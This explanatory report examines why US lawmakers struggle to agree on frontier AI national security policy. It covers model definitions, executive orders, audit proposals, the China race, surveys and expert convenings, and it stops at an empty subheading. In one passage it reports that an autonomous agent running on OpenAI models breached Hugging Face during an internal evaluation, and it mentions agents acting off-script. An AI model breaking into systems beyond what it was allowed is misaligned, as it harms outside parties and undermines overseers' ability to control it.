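# Obstacles to cross-party consensus on frontier AI policy in national security

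## What has to be agreed about frontier AI and national security, and by whom?

Frontier AI in American policy usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. Administrations of both parties have treated these models as a national security matter since 2023. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of the coming session, reported that by November 2026 bills requiring developers to manage the risks had supporters in both parties. Congress had still passed no such law by early December, a month before Democrats take over both chambers under a Republican president. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described urgency among Democrats and some Republicans, but no clear consensus on which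 core ideas could make it into a final bill.

Cross-party consensus means that enough members of both parties agree on a specific measure to enact it and to keep it after a change of power. The second condition matters because federal policy on frontier AI has so far come almost entirely from presidents, and one president can cancel most of what another has ordered.

### Which models count

President Joe Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance" on widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments. A model therefore stops counting as frontier once enough better ones appear. That suits a statement of policy, but a law needs a test that a company can apply to itself, and lawmakers and officials have chosen different tests.

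State laws in California, New York and Illinois set thresholds for computing power, while a House discussion draft of June 2026 aimed at developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill with a sponsor from each party, covers a system only if training it cost over $100 million in computing and, where the operator offers it to others, the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). President Donald Trump's June 2026 order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decide which models qualify based on classified tests of their hacking ability.

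These tests would cover different companies. A revenue test would miss a small laboratory with a dangerous model, and a computing threshold would miss a developer that reaches the same ability with less computing. Outsiders cannot check a classified test. Jack Corrigan, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, objected to the focus on the frontier itself. In DefenseScoop's *America goes all-in on Big AI*, he argued that less powerful models can also pose security risks, and that federal backing for the largest models favours a few rich companies and leaves the United States exposed if China finds a cheaper method.

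### Four security questions

The most familiar worry is that a hostile state, criminal gang or terrorist group could misuse a capable model. In his memorandum, Biden directed government testers to look at offensive cyber operations and at biological and chemical weapons. The cyber risk is already real. Tom's Hardware reported that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws not yet known to a program's makers) across major operating systems and web browsers. Defenders can use the same ability to repair the flaws, so a good deal of policy depends on who gets access first.

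A rival can also steal a model it cannot build. The main target is the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what it can do. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, which is why the 2024 memorandum classed weights as "critical technical artifacts". Advanced chips raise a related problem, since frontier developers need them in very large numbers and smugglers can divert them to buyers who are legally barred from having them.

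Systems may also act outside their instructions without a hostile user. The memorandum called for tests of whether models could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", which many then considered speculative. In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that an autonomous agent running on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal evaluation. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. But the bill may well not cover the kind of event that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that it applies to incidents outside structured testing and to systems offered to third parties, whereas the breach began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

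The remaining question is how the government itself should use AI in war and intelligence work. Biden's memorandum directed agencies to adopt frontier models quickly while guarding against bias, officials who trust a system's output too readily, and secrecy that keeps the public from knowing how agencies use AI. The disagreement is largely over whether the president, Congress, or the company that sells the model should set the limits on this use.

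Answering one question does not settle the others and can make them harder. Government testing addresses misuse, for example, but it puts sensitive details about models and cyber threats on federal computers. The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, warned in its briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that this could make those computers a target. A legislator may reasonably want strict chip controls and no testing mandate, or the reverse.

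### The instruments, and who can stop them

Six instruments carry most of federal policy on frontier AI.

| Instrument | What it is | Who can block or undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A law that both chambers of Congress pass and the president signs; it can bind companies and displace state laws | A majority in either chamber; 41 senators, who can keep most bills from a final vote; the president, unless two thirds of each chamber override the veto; the courts, on constitutional grounds |
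| Executive order | A president's written instruction to federal agencies, under powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives | The courts; Congress, by passing a contrary law or refusing money; any later president, by signature |
| National security memorandum | A president's instruction to the agencies that handle defence, intelligence and related matters, sometimes with a classified annex | The same people as for an executive order, though secrecy can make a challenge harder |
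| Export rule | A Commerce Department regulation that forbids the sale of specified goods or technology abroad or requires a licence for it | The president and the commerce secretary, who can loosen the rule or grant licences; Congress, by statute |
| Procurement contract | The terms on which an agency buys a system from a company | The company, by refusing the terms; the agency, by buying elsewhere; Congress, through conditions on spending |
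| Voluntary agreement | A promise between an agency and a company, usually without legal penalties | Either side, by walking away |

Of these, only a statute can both bind an unwilling company and stay in force under a hostile president. It also needs the most people to agree. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January. That is four short of the 60 votes most bills need, and even further short of the two thirds needed to override a veto.

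The other instruments need fewer people to agree, but they achieve less. Under the typical closing clauses of Trump's June order, agencies carry it out only as existing law and available money allow, and nobody gains a right to enforce it in court. Export rules do bind companies, but the Commerce Department decides on each licence. Kasanmascheff wrote in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that a pending bill would give Congress 30 days to block certain chip licences. But Congress would have to pass a joint resolution to block them, which the president could also veto.

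Voluntary agreements have the most obvious weakness. The Congressional Research Service noted that they leave gaps if a major developer declines to take part or if the government has too little time to find the risks. In practice, though, "voluntary" can be an imprecise description. The same briefing mentions that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) goes further, describing a new Democratic bill to license frontier models as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does. If this is right, part of the dispute is over whether Congress should put into law a power that the White House uses but formally disclaims.

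### Four levels of agreement

Politicians who say they agree about AI may mean different things. They may agree that there is a problem. They may share a goal, such as keeping dangerous models off the market until someone has tested them. They may favour the same policy instrument, or they may have settled its details, such as who does the testing, how long it lasts and what happens to a company that refuses. Congress has a text it can vote on only when those details are agreed.

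Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote the FRONTIER Act together but have yet to agree on preemption, the displacement of state laws by a federal law on the same subject. They agree that frontier AI threatens national security, and they want safeguards that do not smother American innovation. They also agree on a federal statute under which independent verification organisations (licensed private bodies) would check whether developers meet safety requirements. The bill as introduced would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas it covers. Trahan's revised outline of 19 November would displace only weaker state laws and let stricter ones stand. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the start of December, Lau and colleagues reported, though Trahan has said that the two are still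 talking.

A "detail" in this sense can be a major issue. Preemption may be the main reason a developer facing several state laws wants a federal law, and the main reason a state legislator opposes one.

Other disputes are about goals. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence. Trump resists anything that might hinder the AI industry, which he regards as vital to global competition. Compromising on a bill's wording will not reconcile these positions.

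People don't always have to agree on the reasons for a policy before they can agree on the policy itself. Legal theorists call this an incompletely theorised agreement. For example, two members of Congress may both vote for chip controls, one to slow the Chinese army and the other to slow AI development in general.

### Executive policy from 2023 to 2026

Biden set the first general policy on 30 October 2023, in the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Its opening paragraph lists risks to national security alongside fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and weaker competition. Later history suggests that this breadth hurt the order politically, because anyone who disliked its approach to bias or speech had a reason to oppose all of it, including the security provisions.

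Days later the administration announced a US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The institute had no power to compel anyone. In August 2024 it signed agreements with two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release, according to the law firm Covington (2024). The agreements did not cover the other frontier companies or provide for the public to see how the testing went.

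Biden signed the national security memorandum on 24 October 2024, as the 2023 order had called for. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* noted that it ran to nearly 40 pages and covered far more than testing. The memorandum made the institute the industry's main point of contact for voluntary testing and asked it to examine at least two frontier models before their release, within 180 days. It gave the NSA 120 days to develop classified tests for cyber threats, and the Energy Department the same time to seek a way of testing for nuclear and radiological threats. Trump took office 88 days after Biden signed it, so all of these deadlines fell under the new administration.

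Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day, 20 January 2025. In a second order that month, he directed officials to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under the 2023 order, and to draw up a new action plan (White House, 2025). The memorandum was separate and formally stayed in force until Trump replaced it with his own in June 2026.

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", he declared in the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The tasks listed in the statement break much less with the past than this combative language suggests. CAISI stayed inside NIST, remained the industry's main contact for testing, and continued to offer voluntary,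 unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. Lutnick added the study of rival countries' AI systems, including a search for hidden backdoors, and resistance to "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The list no longer includes bias and civil rights. It also omits the autonomy of AI systems, which Biden's memorandum had named, although Lutnick presents the risks he lists only as examples.

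In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie attributes the survival of the core mission to support in both parties. The group wanted the office to survive, but the two lists of tasks largely bear out its reading. The vocabulary changed most. Analysts at the Congressional Research Service see an apparent shift from AI "safety" to AI "security", meaning the protection of AI from outside threats. Biden's memorandum had counted malicious use as a safety matter, so a test of whether a model can help to make a chemical weapon came under "safety" in 2024 and under "security" in 2025. Despite the support in both parties, Congress has never authorised the office, and a later commerce secretary could rename or close it. The House draft of June 2026 would have written CAISI into law with $100 million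 a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

In 2026 the administration moved towards early access to models, probably because of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Tom's Hardware cited reports that an early, unsigned draft of an order would have made review before release mandatory. Trump then declined to sign a voluntary version that gave the government 90 days with a model. Less than two weeks later, on 2 June, he signed one that gave it up to 30 days, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) found no other substantive difference between the two. People within a single administration agreed on the problem, the goal and the instrument, but a difference of 60 days still held up the order. Officials finished the resulting framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White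 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page accord, again voluntary, on internal controls and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) described it as a step back towards a lighter approach. Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. By early December the force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

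## Where do experts from the two parties agree, and where do they part?

In May 2026, Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan argued in The New York Times that Republicans and Democrats already agree on enough to start protecting the country from AI's worst dangers. Ball advised Trump's White House on AI in 2025 and contributed to its official AI strategy, the AI Action Plan. Buchanan was Biden's special adviser on AI. Their essay, *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I.*, appeared a few weeks after the first reports of what Claude Mythos Preview could do to ordinary software.

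### The Ball and Buchanan essay

They argue that AI poses immediate risks to national security and that a "distracted and sclerotic U.S. government" has no strong plan for them. Most of their evidence concerns cyber security. In the essay's Arabic edition, Al-Ittihad's *الذكاء الاصطناعي والأمن القومي الأميركي*, they warn that models from Anthropic and OpenAI have found flaws in basic software that had gone unnoticed for decades, and that attackers could use the same skill against power grids, hospitals and banks. They also expect AI to help design new weapons. They write that if China had built Mythos first, it would have used the model to look for weak points in American government systems. They think the United States still leads because it produces nearly a hundred times as much computing power as China.

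Ball and Buchanan criticise Congress more than the White House because Congress has passed no law to manage AI's risks or to control China's access to the technology. They admit that they "disagree on plenty" (quoted in AI Law Wiki's summary of the essay, 2026) and that each would like to go further in his own way.

Ball and Buchanan can agree that someone should check AI developers, but their other work suggests that they disagree about how much of the checking the government should do. Ball has said that he "opposes literally almost all AI regulation", according to Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’*. Buchanan served in the White House that set up a federal institute to test models. It also moved early to restrict chip exports, which he discussed in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*.

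Both men also have ties to the industry. Buchanan is an outside adviser to Anthropic, as the essay disclosed, and Ball announced in June that he was joining OpenAI, The Free Press reported. *The Federal AI Moat*, a hostile article in the newsletter The Dossier, called the essay "a corporate memo from Anthropic itself", but offered little evidence beyond Buchanan's advisory role and similar language. But the financial interest is real, and it is a good reason to judge the proposals on their content and give less weight to the two men's different parties.

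### Which proposals could become law?

Ball and Buchanan make six recommendations, some much firmer than others.

| Recommendation | What they specify | What legislators or officials would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter export controls | Advanced AI chips, chipmaking equipment and smuggling | Which chips count as advanced, and how far Congress should bind the Commerce Department |
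| Cooperation with China and other rivals on catastrophic risks | A topic, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons | What each side would promise, and how the other could check |
| Compulsory safety audits | Independent expert bodies, with government oversight | Which developers, what standard, what penalty, and what happens to state laws |
| Child safety | Age limits and parental controls | Which products and ages, and how companies would verify a user's age |
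| Jobs and the value of human work | Congress may have to respond | Any actual measure |
| The federal safety institute, now CAISI | More money and experts | How much, and with what legal powers |

Chip controls come closest to a finished measure, because the Commerce Department already runs a licensing system and members of both parties have written bills to tighten it. A president can open talks with China without a statute, but "cooperation" could mean anything from a telephone line to a treaty. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and 16 colleagues asked Trump in September 2026 to seek a formal agreement with China on guardrails and global standards for developing, testing and using frontier models. Their request went further than what Ball and Buchanan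 had described.

Age limits and parental controls are specific enough to write into a bill, but that may not be enough to pass one. AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) noted that a children's internet-safety bill with supporters in both parties has repeatedly stalled. Congress has no proposal on jobs to vote on yet, and Ball and Buchanan themselves regard the damage to jobs as largely hypothetical. Congress could easily give CAISI more money, but that would not solve all of CAISI's problems. In June, Ball wrote in *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that senior officials had fired CAISI's new head within days of his hiring.

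The most ambitious proposal, which takes up one sentence in the essay, is that Congress require audits of developers' "safety claims and processes". Such audits could take very different forms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes four levels of assurance, from an audit of limited duration to continuous verification that can withstand deception. A developer might readily accept the first level but fight the last, which would probably give outsiders far more access to its systems.

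Ball filled in much of the design in June. He proposed that private bodies carry out the audits because government salaries are too low to attract enough technical experts, agencies cannot buy computing power quickly, and foreign governments are more likely to trust an auditor that is independent of American foreign policy. A federal agency or council would license these bodies, and there could be several, such as one for cyber risks and another for biological risks. He left open how to get developers to take part. Congress could require certification, offer certified companies some protection from lawsuits, or have the government buy only from them.

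His scheme covers the company instead of each model. He argued that a threshold based on a model's characteristics soon goes out of date, because a company produces many models, may soon update them daily, and needs less and less computing to reach any given ability. Powerful models can also do harm inside the company before any release. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had similarly argued for aiming a statute at large developers.

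In June, Ball said that a discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan came close to this proposal. Besides the independent audits, their FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to publish risk-management frameworks and report critical safety incidents within days, according to Accounting Today. Apart from the chip controls, the audits probably have the most developed legislative text of the six recommendations.

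People who agree with the sentence in Ball and Buchanan's essay could still vote differently on the bill, because those who want compulsory audits disagree about what the auditors should check. Ball would have them start with each laboratory's own safety framework. He concedes that this tests a company against rules it wrote for itself, but he replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent standard and that the leading laboratories are best placed to try. By contrast, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups told Senate leaders in September that Congress should empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards, and should let states add stricter rules.

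Others object to compulsory audits altogether. The Dossier argued that audits impose fixed costs that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can absorb but a start-up of seven engineers cannot. This objection is weaker against a law that covers only the largest developers. The Dossier also objected that the auditors would come from the same few companies they audit, which is harder to answer. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reported that nearly 70 percent of people with new doctorates in AI go straight to the private sector, and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the laboratories that build them.

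### Five positions that cut across the parties

The wider debate contains at least five positions, and most have adherents in both parties.

Advocates of faster development, many of them Republicans or libertarians, believe the main danger is building and adopting AI too slowly. *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that Sanders' proposed moratorium on new data centres would give America's rivals "a dangerous advantage". But Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who is studying for a master's degree in computer science, also calls himself an "AI optimist". He said in MeriTalk's *Beyer Says Lawmakers Are Behind on AI Policy, Calls for Bipartisan Action* that he would gladly join a Republican effort on a federal framework if it left out anything like the administration's current preemption of state laws.

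China hawks put the contest with Beijing first, and will restrict what American companies sell if that keeps advanced chips out of Chinese hands. Gregory Meeks of New York and Brian Mast of Florida, the senior Democrat and the Republican chairman on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, both hold this view. They disagree with some of the people who want to move fastest on AI. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, vocally supported looser chip controls, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Ball suggested to 80,000 Hours, which interviews people about global risks, that in Trump the country may have its "most dovish president on China" for quite some time.

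People who put catastrophic risk first fear mass death or a permanent loss of human control. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", the Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger wrote in a September post quoted in The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. He put the chance above 10 percent within a decade.

On the right, even writers and editors at the same magazine disagree about this view. Andrew Day, a senior editor at The American Conservative, wrote in *The Left Is Right About AI* that the threat from AI agents acting off-script had become "established fact". He added that his executive director and several regular contributors disagreed with him, although the staff are united on immigration and trade.

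Ball has claimed that "doomers", as their critics call them, are "more at home on the political right" because progressives dislike technology companies too much to believe that they will build anything important. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* likewise argues that the left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI. This may be true of writers and activists, but it fits elected officials less well. The Straits Times reported that Democrats led the calls for new rules in September, joined by fewer Republicans. Those Republicans included Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who spoke of legislation on "catastrophic risks". The Senate majority leader, John Thune, was already writing a bill on such risks with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

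Civil-rights and consumer advocates worry more about systems already in use, and about surveillance, discrimination and unsafe products. Their relations with the catastrophic-risk camp have been poor, although both want regulation. Lawfare's *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* describes a feud in which one side dismisses talk of extinction as "end-of-days hype" and the other treats present harms as trivial by comparison. Some civil libertarians fear the government at least as much as the companies. EFF, a digital-rights group, called the Pentagon's sanctions on Anthropic unconstitutional retaliation for the company's refusal to allow certain military uses and domestic spying.

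Populists believe that a few technology companies have too much power. On the left, Sanders wants to halt the construction of data centres "until strong national safeguards are in place". On the right, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opened an investigation into OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face breach. That month the organisers of a Washington conference on AI listed both Sanders and Steve Bannon, a Trump ally, as speakers. Some social conservatives have their own grievances. *The Tech–Trad Alliance* (Ehrett, 2026) argued that Big Tech is "in the driver's seat" of Trump's coalition and has misled social conservatives.

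These groups can work together. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, signed the September letter to Senate leaders alongside Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. They could all sign because the letter mentioned existential danger, unsafe products and child safety, and asked for a remedy that addressed all three.

Daniel Castro's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) describes two rival cross-party coalitions. Progressive Democrats and populist Republicans could unite to curb the large technology companies and slow AI down, or pragmatists from both parties could unite to speed up its adoption. Castro's think tank favours adoption, and "pragmatic" is his own label for the side he prefers. If he is roughly right, Congress has bipartisan support for two incompatible programmes,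 and a party leader who backs either will have to go against some of their own members.

### The race with China

Members of both parties often say the United States is in a race with China, but they draw opposite conclusions from it. Mollenkamp, in *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*, collected examples from congressional hearings in early 2026. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, invoked an "AI arms race with China" while his committee considered a bill to let the president waive environmental requirements for critical mineral refineries. Andy Barr, also of Kentucky, used the race to argue for more coal. The administration's Action Plan says companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape".

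Meeks shared this premise but complained of too little regulation. By allowing some chip sales to China, he said, the administration "is ceding our advantages in the AI race". Mast, a member of the president's party, cited the race in support of a bill that would require certain chips to carry a mechanism for verifying their location. The disagreement therefore does not strictly follow party lines. Most of the Republicans Mollenkamp quoted wanted fewer domestic rules, but some of them wanted more rules on exports.

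The race with China does not by itself justify any of these measures. The case for fewer domestic rules also depends on whether those rules slow American developers enough to matter, and the case for chip controls depends on whether they hurt China more than the lost sales hurt American firms. Stephan Lang, a former State Department official, told Mollenkamp that people disagree on whether to prevent China from developing the technology or to make China depend on American products. Joe Khawam, a former attorney in the same department, accepted that the competition is real but said the idea of a race is "used to unlock" other policies that need to be judged on their own merits. Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican who talks about the race himself, worried that "we just keep saying it" without a strategy.

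In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, criticizes the version of the argument that calls for fewer rules. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice," the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to win. He argues that it rests on three false assumptions.

1. The lead must last. Abiri replies that AI abilities spread quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in 13 months, he writes, citing Stanford University's AI Index for 2025.
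2. Regulation must slow innovation substantially. Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment, and that environmental standards helped to create electric-car makers such as Tesla and BYD.
3. The speed gained must improve security on balance. He expects deregulation to spread tools for cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term and for biological weapons later, and eventually to lead countries to deploy systems they cannot control.

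If each country reasons in this way, all of them remove their safeguards and all become less safe, hence his title.

Abiri's second point has the least support, since, as he notes, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. Car factories and frontier laboratories may respond to rules differently. On his first point, a narrow gap in test scores does not mean that the two countries have equal capacity. A country also needs chips to run a model on a large scale, and Ball and Buchanan see an enormous American advantage in chips.

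Probably the best reply is that the lead is short, and that this makes it more valuable. ChinaTalk summarizes Buchanan's position as saying that leadership in computing gives the United States "time, not safety". Defenders can use even a few months to repair the flaws that a model like Mythos finds, before a rival has a similar tool. Delay then does more harm as the rival gets closer. A 30-day review, the maximum under Trump's June order, would use up half of a two-month lead but very little of a two-year one. Ball adds that developers earn back much of the enormous cost of training in the few months after a model's release, so each week of waiting cuts into that income.

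This reply supports fast, predictable rules. It does not support having none, and neither Ball nor Buchanan thinks it does. Abiri's argument is therefore strong against dismantling oversight in general but weaker against the objection that a particular review takes too long. It also complicates the chip hawks' case, because hardware controls gain less time if AI capabilities spread rapidly by other routes.

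### Submissions to the 2025 AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House asked for public comments on its upcoming Action Plan. Just Security, a website on law and national security, compared submissions from companies, trade groups, think tanks and others. Nearly all expressed concern about China's progress, and most wanted a stronger Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. Most also wanted federal agencies to adopt AI faster. Anthropic and others asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, which Lutnick renamed about three months later, and to establish it in law. The Center for Data Innovation also wanted to keep the institute, but with a narrower focus on standards. It and two security think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, all proposed a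 national database of AI incidents.

The submissions diverged once they reached obligations and costs:

- Google, OpenAI and the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, wanted federal law to displace state rules.
- Google opposed compulsory disclosures that might reveal trade secrets or help attackers get around a model's safeguards.
- The Center for Data Innovation thought that existing export controls hurt American firms "without meaningfully slowing China's progress", while Anthropic wanted more action against smuggling.
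- The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, warned agencies against rushing to buy "snake oil" and asked for independent oversight of AI in national security.
- OpenAI described its right to train on copyrighted material as a "matter of national security". News publishers wanted licensing agreements.

The Center for AI Policy's *The Elite Eight* (2025) is more hopeful about the same material. It lists eight safety proposals that the advocacy group considered both useful and feasible: independent national security audits, published risk frameworks, better protection of laboratories, research into how models reach their outputs, stronger export enforcement, emergency exercises, mandatory reporting of cyber breaches, and continued support for NIST.

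The group often cited support for something milder than the proposal. For mandatory evaluation before release, for example, it quoted Google, which had asked the government to "work with industry" on standard protocols, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that wanted federal testing to continue. In the quoted statements, neither endorses a legal requirement. For breach reporting, the group cited OpenAI's description of AI as "critical infrastructure" and Google's call for more sharing of threat information, which also stop short of supporting a mandate.

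Support for export enforcement was firmer. The US Chamber of Commerce, usually wary of new burdens on business, agreed that the bureau needed adequate resources and modernisation. The group itself suggested an extra $75 million a year and a one-off $100 million for computer systems.

This overlap is weaker evidence of cross-party agreement than it may appear. The contributors were organisations with their own interests, writing to a Republican administration that had revoked Biden's order less than two months before the March deadline. They had good reason to present their requests as ways to beat China.

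### What surveys of officials and voters show

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. The officials gave their views on AI's likely effects between 2025 and 2050, whether the government should regulate it, and a list of possible policies.

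| Share agreeing that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The gap between the parties halved, from 32 percentage points to 16, because Republicans moved much further than Democrats. Hatz and colleagues caution that they cannot attribute the change to ChatGPT alone. In 2022 the officials were almost evenly split over whether AI's overall impact by 2100 would be good or bad. A year later, 55 percent expected it to be bad and 22 percent expected it to be good.

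Democratic and Republican local officials gave similar answers on most of AI's risks and benefits, but differed more over what to do. Republicans showed less support for a wide range of measures, including bias audits of hiring systems, stronger antitrust rules and subsidies for making chips in the United States. Still, across both parties, 80 percent favoured stricter data privacy rules and 72 percent wanted regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are "safe, robust, and fair". The second question combines safety with fairness, which policymakers in Washington have since debated separately, so it cannot show how many Republicans would support safety regulation without fairness requirements.

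The survey is less informative about national security. About a quarter of the officials answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect international conflict or the chance of a war between great powers, and 52 percent felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI in their jobs. They also answered before AI had become a prominent dispute between the national parties, and before any model had Mythos's capabilities.

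Newer polls cover voters. In the spring of 2025 researchers using the RAND American Life Panel found that 37 percent of respondents considered American leadership in AI "critical". In March 2026 Quinnipiac University found that 80 percent were concerned about AI and 70 percent expected it to reduce job opportunities. Mollenkamp, who reported these figures, did not break them down by party, so they cannot show whether voters have a gap like the one among local officials, or whether that gap has kept narrowing since 2023.

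In February and March 2026, NBC News asked 1,000 registered voters which party would handle AI well. Republicans got 20 percent and Democrats 19, a difference too small to be meaningful in a sample of that size, while 33 percent said neither party would be good at it. Neither party therefore had a clear advantage on the issue, which left politicians some freedom to compromise but little electoral reason to do so. Dan Cassino, who directs Fairleigh Dickinson University's poll, told Mollenkamp that he had not seen candidates "running hard" on AI safety. Voters of both parties were angrier about data centres, which many blamed for rising energy prices.

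## What have cross-party convenings proposed, and what became of it?

Voters have put little pressure on either party to settle these questions, and much of the search for agreement has taken place in private meetings of experts and officials, known in Washington as convenings. An organisation invites people who would not normally work together, usually promises not to quote them by name, and afterwards publishes what they seemed to agree on. Ball and Buchanan were both invited to one in February 2026, three months before their essay in The New York Times.

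### How a convening works

The funders of cross-party convenings may have their own views on AI policy. Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance, runs the Ashby Workshops, a yearly meeting at a resort in Middleburg, Virginia. Philanthropists fund it, and it takes no money from corporations, including frontier AI companies, according to Fathom's *The Paradoxes of Urgency* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, held a series of events in 2025 with money from the Future of Life Institute. An institute employee also wrote one of the three briefing papers for participants in the cyber security event, as the federation's *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) discloses.

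The organiser also chooses the guests. Todd Essig, a psychoanalyst who attended the Ashby Workshops in 2025, writes in *From the Thick of It* that Fathom's leaders invited him after hearing of the council on AI that he co-chairs and talking with him several times. People who want Washington to leave AI alone have less reason to spend days discussing how to govern it, and organisers have less reason to look for them. Participants can therefore broadly agree that the government should act even when Congress is deeply divided.

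Many convenings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which guests may use what they hear but may not reveal, without permission, who said it or who else was there. Essig thought the rule let the most prominent guests speak candidly. A Republican official could, for example, argue for a testing requirement without having to defend it in public. But readers of a proposal cannot tell whether both parties supported it, or whether one party did and a few guests kept quiet.

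Guests at the Ashby Workshops do not appear to have voted on anything. Facilitators took notes in small groups, Essig recalls, and Fathom used these to write a public report, *The Ashby Workshops* (2025), and a longer one for attendees only. Phrases such as "strong consensus" are therefore the organisers' impressions, although readers can check some of them against the workshop notes in the public report's appendix. According to the opening summary, "many if not most" guests wanted guardrails and advance testing to address the most extreme risks. The closest match in the notes comes from one of six workshops, where the note-taker thought the room leaned towards testing up front. Another person in that workshop said that theoretical risk "is not good enough" and asked for specific market failures.

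### The Ashby Workshops of January 2025

Fathom held the first meeting on 8 and 9 January 2025, less than two weeks before Trump returned to office. It brought together 180 leaders from government, business, universities and civil society. Selected guests were to write recommendations for the incoming Congress and administration, according to Fathom's invitation page, *The Ashby Workshops*.

Fathom later named guests from both parties. They included former Republican congressmen Patrick McHenry and Mick Mulvaney, who was also acting chief of staff in Trump's first term. Megan Smith, Barack Obama's chief technology officer, was there too. Essig mentions several current and former members of Congress, but the public list includes no serving member.

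The two points with the strongest support were that the United States must lead the world in AI and that the public needs to be taught about it. Neither is a specific proposal for Congress to enact. "Leadership" was also broad enough for nearly everyone to support, whether they wanted fewer rules or better ones, because guests wanted the country to lead in governance as well as in the power of its models.

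Guests also broadly supported more specific proposals: more electricity for data centres, faster permits for energy projects, stronger security at frontier laboratories, and outside testing of models. They wanted rules that could change with the technology because they feared that a law written around today's models would soon be obsolete.

#### Testing and laboratory security

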